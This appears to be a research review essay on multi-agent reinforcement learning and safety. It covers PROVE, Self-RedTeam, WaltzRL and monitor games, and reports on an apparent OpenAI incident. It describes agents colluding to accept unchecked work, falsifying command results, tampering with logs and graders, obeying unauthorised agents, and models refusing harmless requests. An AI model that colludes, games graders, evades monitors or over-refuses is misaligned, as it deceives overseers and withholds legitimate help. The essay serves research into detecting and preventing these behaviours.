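*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do tasks and check each other's work. It used a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced earlier that year. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete separate tasks, such as analysing code or extracting records. The agents exchange messages over five rounds, then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

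The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete log of tool calls. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but messages are limited to 200 characters each and an agent can send only about 1,000 in total, so the only way to obey the rule is to reject.

After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work and receive 10 points for each match. Each agent then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes. The agents' instructions are to maximise their points while complying with the rule, so accepting work without the log is clear disobedience.

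An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log, even if neither intends to deceive. Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and agents began to collude in 93.6% of games. The agents' weights did not change during the game, so they learned to collude from the feedback and notes in their memory.

The incentive is simple to derive. Suppose an agent has no log and its partner's work is correct with probability p. Accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so the gain from accepting is

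$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

This is positive whenever p is above one half. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B solves about 87% of the tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. If it solved 95%, accepting would earn 9.5 and rejecting 0.5. Agents therefore lose more by obeying the rule as they get better at their tasks.

The ten models' scores support this prediction only weakly. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, the correlation between task success and collusion is 0.46, which is not significant at the 5% level because, with ten models, it would have to exceed 0.63. Google's Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%, although Gemma solved slightly more tasks.

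A developer could try to fix the incentive by penalising agents for approving bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, an incorrect one earns −1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. The average rewards without the log are then

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p$$

Rejecting is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11. At 0.95 it must exceed 36, and at 0.99 it must exceed 196. It works like the monitor's fine in the theory section, except that agents are less likely to be caught as they improve, because the penalty applies only when the unchecked work turns out to be bad. A penalty that works for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

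### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE replaces the outcome reward with a process-based one that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Full log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of p. But rejecting earns only 0, so an agent still has a reason to obtain the log and judge the work correctly. A program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99% of them appear in the partner's messages. The agents see the same points and feedback as before, and the new reward affects only the updates to their weights.

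The method also addresses credit assignment. A game involves hundreds of calls to the model, and only a few of them are verdicts. If each game received one total score, GRPO would reinforce everything in the less collusive games, including any unchecked approvals. PROVE instead rewards each call for the result it most directly affects:

- A verdict receives the reward in the table.
- A message receives the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what each can check.
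- A private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict.
- A task-solving call receives +1 if the agent's own answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

The algorithm then compares each call with the same call in three other attempts at the same sequence of tasks. For example, if three agents reject without the log and one accepts, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Each rejection then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the acceptance gets about −1.73. If all four accept, their rewards are equal and this verdict has no effect on the update.

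Luo and colleagues trained a small adapter on Qwen3.6-27B using only 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new task sequences in games of ten episodes. The last two rows of the table also include a version of the game in which agents can send the full log.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
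| Verdicts that accept incorrect work | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The 95% interval for the change in task success runs from a 5.2-point loss to a 4.0-point gain, so training caused no detectable loss, but a modest one remains possible.

The trained model also followed the rule when the researchers reworded it or changed the message limit, with collusion in at most 1.7% of episodes. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained model accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner still did so in 69.0%. Training one agent therefore protects only the checks it makes.

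The agents' private notes suggest how the training worked. After being told that a proper rejection was wrong, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and after 72% of those notes it accepted without the log in the next episode. The trained model wrote such notes 32% of the time and accepted without the log after only 9% of them. These rates are approximate because the researchers identified the notes by keywords.

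### What obedience costs in this game

A model that rejected everything would also have a collusion rate of zero, so the version in which agents can send the log tests whether the trained model still accepts work after receiving it. Once the full log had arrived, the model accepted 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% before training. But a third of its verdicts in this version still accepted work without an exact copy of the log, down from 47.5%. In some of these cases, the model had received a complete log in a slightly different format. Under a looser check that ignores formatting, unchecked approvals fell from 35.0% to 21.0%, a much smaller drop than the fall in collusion from 65% to 1%.

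Obedience greatly lowers the pair's score when the log can't be sent. Judging by the published figures, the share of verdicts matching the true quality of the work fell from 64.5% to 17.5% after training. The pair's average score therefore fell from 12.9 to 3.5 points per episode, out of a possible 20. This would be a severe trade-off if capability meant points in the game.

Most of the lost points came from approvals that the instructions prohibited, so the number of tasks solved is a better measure of capability. But a check that rejects nearly all correct work is of little use. The message limit causes these rejections, and no training method can make a rule useful if agents cannot both follow it and approve good work.

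### A trade-off that appeared and then disappeared

In the experiment most relevant to the tax claim, Luo and colleagues removed only the rewards for task-solving calls. They compared the two methods after four updates, in six-episode games where the log could not be sent.

| Model | Collusive episodes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Trained without rewards for task-solving | 25.0% | 80.8% |
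| Trained with rewards for task-solving | 8.3% | 86.7% |

The third model colluded less than the second and had higher task success, so the second was not on the Pareto frontier. The first two rows alone might suggest that reducing collusion lowers task success. A plausible explanation is that the same weights solve tasks and review work, so training them only to review let their task-solving skill decline, and a separate reward for solving tasks prevented this.

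Each model attempted only 120 tasks, so the fall from 85.8% to 80.8% is six tasks, and the researchers give no interval for this comparison. The 5.8-point difference between the two trained models is better supported, with an interval of 1.7 to 10.0 points. However, this interval does not cover variation between training runs, and the researchers report only one run of each method.

The experiment also didn't compare the successful method, which trained the model both to solve tasks and to follow the rule, with training the same model only to solve tasks. Training without the rule might have raised task success further, and that difference would be the true alignment tax. So the result shows that a developer can avoid losing existing skill, but it doesn't establish that the alignment tax is zero.

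PROVE is a preprint, and its results come from one model and one game. The method needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as approving code only after the tests pass. It also needs authentic evidence, because the reviewing agent can't compare the log it receives with the original. An agent that forged its log might therefore deceive even a well-trained reviewer. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident falsified command results, so forgery is a realistic concern.

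### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Many safety judgements can't be made by comparing text with a log. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier as the judge. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender.

The attacker rewrites a request, trying to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then answers and earns reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite reward on each, so it also gains from provoking a needless refusal. It earns a separate reward for keeping the original request's intent. The attacker and defender both reason privately before they write.

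The researchers prove that if this contest reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could use it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The result applies to a simplified game, depends on the judge's standard of safety, and doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

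The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. "Ordinary examples" means the model also learned from its own earlier answers to harmless requests. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
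|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender trained alone | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender alone, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play with hidden reasoning made the model much safer but greatly reduced the quality of its ordinary answers. Adding ordinary examples restored that quality but made the model somewhat less robust. Self-play without hidden reasoning kept the quality of ordinary answers without any added examples, so the safety reward can't fully explain the loss of general ability. Learning to write in the new reasoning format may have caused much of it.

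Liu and colleagues say that hidden reasoning reduces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The effect was small for Qwen. Without hidden reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% with the full method. But the full method also included ordinary examples, half of which were answers to harmless requests from the same dataset as this test. Those examples could account for much of the improvement.

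A defender trained alone scored almost perfectly against its training attacks but was much weaker against new ones. Once a defender blocks every attack in a fixed set, it has little left to learn from them. In self-play, blocking an attack lowers the attacker's reward, which pushes the attacker to find another.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender also became repetitive, using one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. Part of the self-play defender's advantage, however, may come simply from practice with disguised attacks. The training requests that the researchers describe were all plain until the attacker disguised them, so the defender trained alone may have seen only the plain versions. Training it on a fixed set of varied, disguised attacks would make the comparison fairer.

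The gains were also uneven. The success rate of PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines an attack, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several conversational turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam preserved the Qwen models' scores on AlpacaEval, a measure of general ability. It made Llama safer but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 24.7% to 21.4%, even with ordinary examples included.

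### A second agent that corrects the first

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two agents that both benefit from a better answer, unlike an attacker and a defender, who have opposite interests. Their method, WaltzRL, uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They presented it at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent decides whether the answer is unsafe or a needless refusal. If so, the feedback agent explains how to improve it and the conversation agent revises it. Users receive the revised answer, so both agents remain in use after training.

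The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful enough not to count as a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the improvement it brings:

$$R_{\text{improvement}} = R_{\text{revised answer}} - R_{\text{first answer}}$$

The reward is 1 for turning a bad answer into a good one and −1 for spoiling a good answer, but it is set to 0 if the feedback agent labelled the first answer incorrectly. Without this condition, the agent became worse at recognising which answers needed improvement.

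The condition also removes the penalty for spoiling good answers. The feedback agent comments on a good answer only after labelling it wrongly, and the wrong label multiplies the −1 penalty by 0. To compensate, the first stage of training freezes the conversation agent and rewards correct labels directly. The second stage drops that reward and trains both agents. Labelling accuracy stayed about the same through the second stage, so the missing penalty seems to have done little harm.

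The table gives average rates over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests.

| System | Unsafe answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a blocking filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One agent trained with the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One trained agent with a blocking filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two agents without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
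| Only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both agents trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

A blocking filter replaces any answer it flags as unsafe with a refusal, so it reduces unsafe answers but increases needless refusals. Training both agents led to fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals than every alternative in the table. On WildJailbreak, one of the three sets of attacks, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On one set of harmless requests, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%.

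Much of this improvement did not require a second agent. Training one agent with the same reward accounts for 17.1 of the 18.1 points by which refusals fell, and 14.3 of the 22.8 points by which unsafe answers fell. Adding the second agent mainly reduced unsafe answers further. Refusals fell mostly on OR-Bench, whose larger collection supplied training requests. On the other set of harmless requests, they fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

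Detailed feedback also mattered. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a standard sentence based on the correct label, such as an instruction to avoid needless refusal. Unsafe answers fell to 7.0%, but the model still refused 16.6% of harmless requests. It may need an explanation of why a request is harmless before it will answer.

General ability changed little, although the training used no ordinary requests. Scores stayed at about 68% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fell from 34.8% to 33.8% on difficult science questions. The AlpacaEval score fell from 37.2% for the original model to 35.3% for the full system. The feedback agent intervened on 6.7% of these ordinary prompts, compared with 42.6% before training, so it had few chances to interfere.

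### What protected capability

The easiest way for an agent to look safe is to refuse or reject everything, and the more successful designs all discourage this. PROVE penalises an agent for rejecting good work once the log has arrived, Self-RedTeam's defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, and WaltzRL gives no reward for a needless refusal.

PROVE, Self-RedTeam and WaltzRL also protected ordinary skills. PROVE rewarded task-solving separately, and Self-RedTeam added ordinary examples. Removing either protection lowered performance, although hidden reasoning makes the Self-RedTeam result harder to interpret. WaltzRL instead put the feedback role in a separate network, which rarely intervened in ordinary conversations. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful prover shared its weights with a prover that was learning to give wrong answers. This may explain part of the helpful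 prover's lower accuracy, but nobody has tested the same game with separate networks.

The agents evidently didn't need to cooperate. Self-RedTeam's roles have opposed rewards, WaltzRL's agents both gain from better answers, and each PROVE agent earns reward for its own verdicts. All three methods use a judge that the agents don't control, so an agent can't raise its reward just by getting its partner's approval.

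If that judge is a neural network, reward hacking remains a danger. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with a different classifier and running some tests with other judges. The safety gains remained, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to score well with one judge.

A preprint by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trains the monitor as well as the agent. The monitor reads everything the agent did. It earns c points for correctly exposing deception, loses c for a false accusation or missed deception, and gets 0 for correctly reporting none. A fixed verifier awards these points and, when it confirms deception, penalises the agent. The monitor therefore has an incentive to keep checking, which outcome feedback did not give the agents in Shi and colleagues' game.

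Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is free of deception under two main conditions. The expected penalty must exceed what an agent can gain by deceiving, and the verifier's expected score for every possible report must be within c/2 of the correct score. Larger errors could lower a correct report's score and raise an incorrect one's enough to reverse their order. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report up to 39.8% more task success without deception than the strongest rival method. This measure combines capability with honesty, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

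The condition on the penalty raises the difficulty that Luo and colleagues identified, because the penalty must grow if deception becomes more profitable or harder to confirm as agents improve. PROVE avoids this by checking whether the log arrived, but that works only where a developer can specify the necessary evidence in advance. Luo and colleagues suggest making that evidence harder to forge by using signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not alter.

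## Restricting or staging multi-agent training

The trials described so far kept multi-agent training but changed what it rewarded. A developer could instead leave it out or confine it to one stage of a model's development. According to the restriction claim, this avoids some harm but loses some capability. The loss depends on how much capability multi-agent training adds.

### What training agents together adds

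Zhao, Hu and colleagues report some of the largest gains in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to work in small teams on games, planning, coding and maths. On long planning tasks, models trained alone with GRPO reached 14.0% to 47.0% accuracy, while the trained teams reached 96.0% to 99.5%. Average gains were much smaller in coding (3.87% to 7.62%) and maths (9.0% to 17.93%).

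Zhao and colleagues changed how GRPO forms its groups. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but in a team each agent's prompt includes what the others have written, so separate attempts no longer share a prompt after the first turn. They had each agent write four candidate replies at every turn, scored them against one another, and continued from the best.

Each agent's reward was the sum of a team reward and an individual reward for its own part. In a coding team, for example, the tester's individual reward depends on whether a correct reference program passes its tests. A test that any program would pass also earns that reward, so only the team reward can give the tester a reason to catch errors.

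The teams and the single agents started from the same model, had up to four turns and sampled four replies at a time. But every agent in a team replies in each turn, so a team of two can call the model twice as often as a single agent. The headline comparison also combines the effects of having teammates and of training with them, since the single agent has neither. A developer who gave up multi-agent training could still put separately trained models in a team, and would lose only the gains from training them together.

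Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three kinds of team using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each type of role its own adapter and rewarded every role for the team's final answer. The table shows how many percentage points each trained team scored above a single answer from a model trained alone. Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties.

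| Team | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 | +3.5 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer | +4.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.3 |

Comparing a team with a single answer is a weak test, because the team writes several answers. Zeng and colleagues therefore also filled every role in the same team with copies of the model trained alone, without further training. This matched or beat joint training for the voting and orchestrated teams. In maths with a 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the jointly trained voting team scored 1.6 points above a single answer from the model trained alone, but 2.8 points below a voting team of copies of that model.

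Joint training beat this stronger standard only for the generator and evaluator, at every size in maths and at the two smaller sizes in code. Much of their advantage in maths came from working around a limit of 5,120 tokens (word fragments) per reply, which cut off many first attempts. The evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back, and the generator learned to complete them.

At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator. Letting the model trained alone write one longer answer closed most of the gap. However, when both generators followed the fixed rule at 1.7 billion parameters, the jointly trained one still did clearly better, so joint training had improved the generator itself.

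Some gains also shrank with further training. In maths, the accuracy of the voting and orchestrated teams peaked and then fell at the two larger sizes. The three voters shared one adapter, which took three optimisation steps for each step the aggregator's adapter took. Merging those three steps into one delayed the decline, so the decline looks more like a fault in the training set-up than a limit of multi-agent training. Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once and did not equalise tokens or computing time between the teams and single agents.

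In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a lone executor. All the roles ran on one 7-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed fixed. An automatic search improved the roles' prompts, with the same total number of model calls for the team as for the lone executor.

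The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and the lone executor completed 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points worse for the team to 7 points better. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task during the test, so resource use was matched only during the search. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and neither role changed what the executor did. These results are evidence about organising agents into teams rather than training them together.

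These results suggest that a developer loses little capability by giving up joint training when agents work in parallel and another agent combines their answers. The loss may be larger when agents respond to one another over several turns, or plan over long sequences as the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study did. But all the models were small and the agents were cooperating, so the studies don't test whether competition builds skills that other training can't. They give a rough estimate of the capability lost by restricting joint training, but none of them measured alignment, so they don't show whether the restriction would improve it.

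A developer can also restrict training to part of a team. Zeng and colleagues report that Moonshot AI froze the subagents when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model, to avoid unclear credit assignment and unstable training. Frozen subagents can't learn to collude, but the agent in charge can still learn to exploit them, as Piche and colleagues' model did with a frozen GPT-5 nano. Restrictions can also fail in practice. OpenAI meant most of its agents to train alone, but a shared service let them communicate.

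### Starting with competition and moving away from it

Ngo's series *Shaping safer goals* includes a proposal to use multi-agent training early and then leave it behind. He orders four kinds of training from the safest to the most dangerous:

1. training a language model to answer questions
2. reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games
3. reinforcement learning on general tasks in a large simulated world
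4. reinforcement learning in competition with other agents

Ngo expects general intelligence to be harder to build with the safer kinds of training. A question-answering system may have no goals of its own, but it has never acted in a world, and in 2020 many researchers thought that understanding required such experience. Competition supplies endless challenges but can teach deception and aggression. Ngo therefore suggests starting with competition and moving the agent to progressively safer kinds of training as it becomes more capable.

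The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the safer kinds of training are hard mainly at the start, so an agent that is already intelligent will keep improving after it moves to them. Ngo argued that developers can make language tasks almost arbitrarily difficult, and that a capable agent needs less frequent reward to learn. The second is that the agent will lose the dangerous habits it learned from competing. Ngo was very unsure of this, and suggested finding and removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals before training continues.

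His own argument about motives counts against the second hypothesis. If long early training fixes an agent's motives, starting with competition gives the most dangerous training the most influence over those motives. A later stage would have to be long enough to replace them, and removing the parts of the agent that pursue goals would require a reliable way to locate those parts.

Language models have weakened the case for the first hypothesis because they can acquire broad abilities from text, which gives developers less need to begin with competition. They first learn to predict text, which is near the safe end of Ngo's list, and developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. Ngo noticed that this was the reverse of his proposed order. This order also carries a risk, because reinforcement learning with other agents comes just before people use the model, and no safer stage follows to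 correct what the model learned from it.

One commenter objected that even a question-answering system may not be very safe, because suggesting a good advertising slogan, for example, requires a model of human psychology and some way to search for words that sell. Another commenter thought the differences between the four kinds were too small to matter if all four were very likely to end in disaster. Ngo replied that he was less convinced that a question-answering system would develop long-term goals. Results from El and Zou's models, which only wrote text, suggest that the reward matters here as well as the task.

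### Do early lessons persist?

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) appears to test whether language models' early experience in social dilemmas carries over to later ones. The researchers had four models play a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played shorter dilemmas, starting with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. After each of these shorter games, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons based on the record of play. The researchers put these lessons at the start of the players' next prompts and did not change any model's weights.

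| Preparation | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One shorter public goods game, with lessons | 199.0 |
| All the shorter games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All the shorter games from simple to complex, with lessons | 153.6 |
| The same games, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full series with lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4%. In one case, an agent cited its lessons from the prisoner's dilemma as a reason to defect from the first round, although cooperation was easier to sustain in the longer game. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they coded, compared with under 5% when neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons.

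They conclude that the lessons, not the sequence of games, caused the harm. But only the lessons seem to have carried over from one game to the next. If so, the agents given neutral advice had no memory of the earlier games, and their result shows nothing about the effect of playing them. It is also unclear why these agents earned more than the group with no preparation.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Agents with no preparation earned only 184.4 in a separate experiment on what appears to be the same game, and the drop would be 17% against that baseline.

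The study doesn't test Ngo's order, because it ordered its games from simple to complex, not from dangerous to safe. It does show that a written lesson from a game that rewards defection can mislead an agent in a game where cooperation would earn more reward. A developer can delete such a lesson from a prompt, but a habit stored in a model's weights is harder to find and remove. Testing Ngo's idea would require training copies of one model on the same multi-agent and single-agent tasks in different orders, then comparing their skills and conduct.

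### Environments that select for obedience

Ngo also proposes designing multi-agent environments that reward obedience. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that is too complicated for it to do alone. A worker receives the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands. The instructions change even within a task, so a worker that stops following commands does badly. Over a wide enough range of tasks, any other goal the worker might learn should at some point receive less reward than obedience.

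He adds that each worker should train with many different planners, so it doesn't learn to obey just one. He also suggests three changes that make it more useful for agents to listen to others: letting them see less of their surroundings than the planner does, choosing tasks that need large-scale coordination, and giving them a permanent record they can all read and write.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how this could go wrong. Its agents used a shared record to spread methods of breaking into other systems, and one went ahead with an attack it had doubts about on an unfamiliar agent's say-so. A worker trained to obey many different planners might well do the same, because nothing in Ngo's environment teaches it to refuse orders from someone without authority. He does recognise the related danger that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents but not humans.

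Adding impostors to the training could improve the design. Following their commands would lower the reward, so the worker would have to learn whom to obey as well as how. This would require a reliable sign of authority, such as a channel that only the real planner can use. If the worker judged by tone or confidence, impostors could learn to imitate the planner's.

### Rewarding agents for stopping

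OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident includes training of this kind. It is building some environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions when they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive peers. OpenAI is also extending its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

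A reward for stopping could make agents less persistent on hard tasks that they could solve. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an accepted solution, s points for correctly reporting a broken task, and nothing for a false report. After several failures, an agent thinks that the task is broken with probability b. If the task is sound, the agent will solve it with probability q by continuing. Reporting earns more than continuing when

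$$b\,s > (1-b)\,q$$

If s is 1 and q is 0.2, reporting becomes the better choice once b passes one sixth, so the agent would abandon many sound tasks. Lowering s to 0.2 keeps the agent working until b reaches one half, but a reward that small gives it little reason to report rather than cheat.

At that point, both honest choices earn an average of 0.1 points. If a successful cheat earns 1 point and a detected one earns nothing, the grader must catch more than 90% of cheats for honesty to earn more on average. With s at 1, the threshold is 50%. If a detected cheat instead loses a point, the thresholds fall to 45% and 25%. A developer that wants persistent agents therefore depends more on detecting cheats. OpenAI has not published the rewards it uses, so the size of this effect in its training is unknown.

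Grading also requires knowing whether a task is broken. A developer can break some tasks on purpose so the correct response is known, but may not know whether others are broken, as with the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved. If the grader accepts any plausible report, an agent can earn points by calling hard tasks broken. It could also damage a task and then report the damage, or ask questions it doesn't need answered.

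Repairing impossible tasks would reduce agents' incentive to cheat without rewarding them for giving up. OpenAI says it already does this, but some faults still get through. Removing every task that no model has solved would be simpler, but it would also discard the hardest solvable tasks, which may be the ones that teach new skills. A model that never encountered an impossible task in training would have no practice at stopping when it can't succeed.

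Scoring an agent's methods won't necessarily make it use honest ones. In July, many agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check their methods, so they looked for a way around the check. Some also tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their message logs, putting malicious code into the grader's environment, or printing text meant to mislead the grader. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors saw.

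PROVE's process-based reward was harder to game because a program only had to check whether a log had arrived. OpenAI's graders have to judge a much wider range of conduct, often with another model as the judge. As with Wei and colleagues' penalty, reviewers would need a different judge to tell whether misconduct had fallen or agents had only learned to hide it.

### Training agents whom to trust

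OpenAI plans to continue multi-agent training, with more training in communication between agents, including how to resist manipulation through unverified channels. Banning communication outright could make agents cooperate less. Madmoun and Lahlou tested four models in a stag hunt, a game in which players gain most if they all choose the joint hunt, but a player who chooses it alone does badly. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each player could send a single word first.

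Communication didn't always help, however. In the public goods game with its standard payoffs, it raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled willingness to cooperate. When each contribution was worth more to the group, communication raised contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. Agents therefore need to learn when to trust a message, and a high rate of cooperation alone doesn't show that they have.

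Training agents to distrust messages could make them refuse legitimate work from other agents, much as safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. A fair test would include both genuine and forged assignments and report how often agents accept each. It would also measure how long the team takes, since checking every message could use up the time that delegation saves.

OpenAI's August documents give no results for any of these changes to training, though OpenAI said it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models.

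The slowdown is easier to see. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of new models for two weeks, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. It also now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, which takes more computing power.

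While the large run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. This also stages training, but by the size of the run instead of the kind of environment. OpenAI plans to set levels of misconduct at which it will contain a run, correct it during training, or make changes before the next one. Small runs could miss problems that appear only with more training. A threshold based on the overall rate of unauthorised communication would also have missed the rise in serious cases during IM1's training.
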